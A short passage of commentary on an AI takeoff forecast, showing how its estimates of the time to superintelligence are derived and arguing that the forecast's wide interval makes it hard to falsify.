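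Claims about the later stages are harder to test. *Takeoff Forecast* estimates that getting from an AI vastly better than the best human researchers to superintelligence would take people 95 years of work without AI's help, with an 80 percent interval from 2.4 years to a million. Dividing by the forecast's speedup of 250 gives a central estimate of about four and a half months and a range from under four days to 4,000 years. The scenario names a month for superintelligence, so it can fail by the end of 2027. The 80 percent interval of the forecast behind it runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, so most people now debating the forecast will not live long enough to see it fail.
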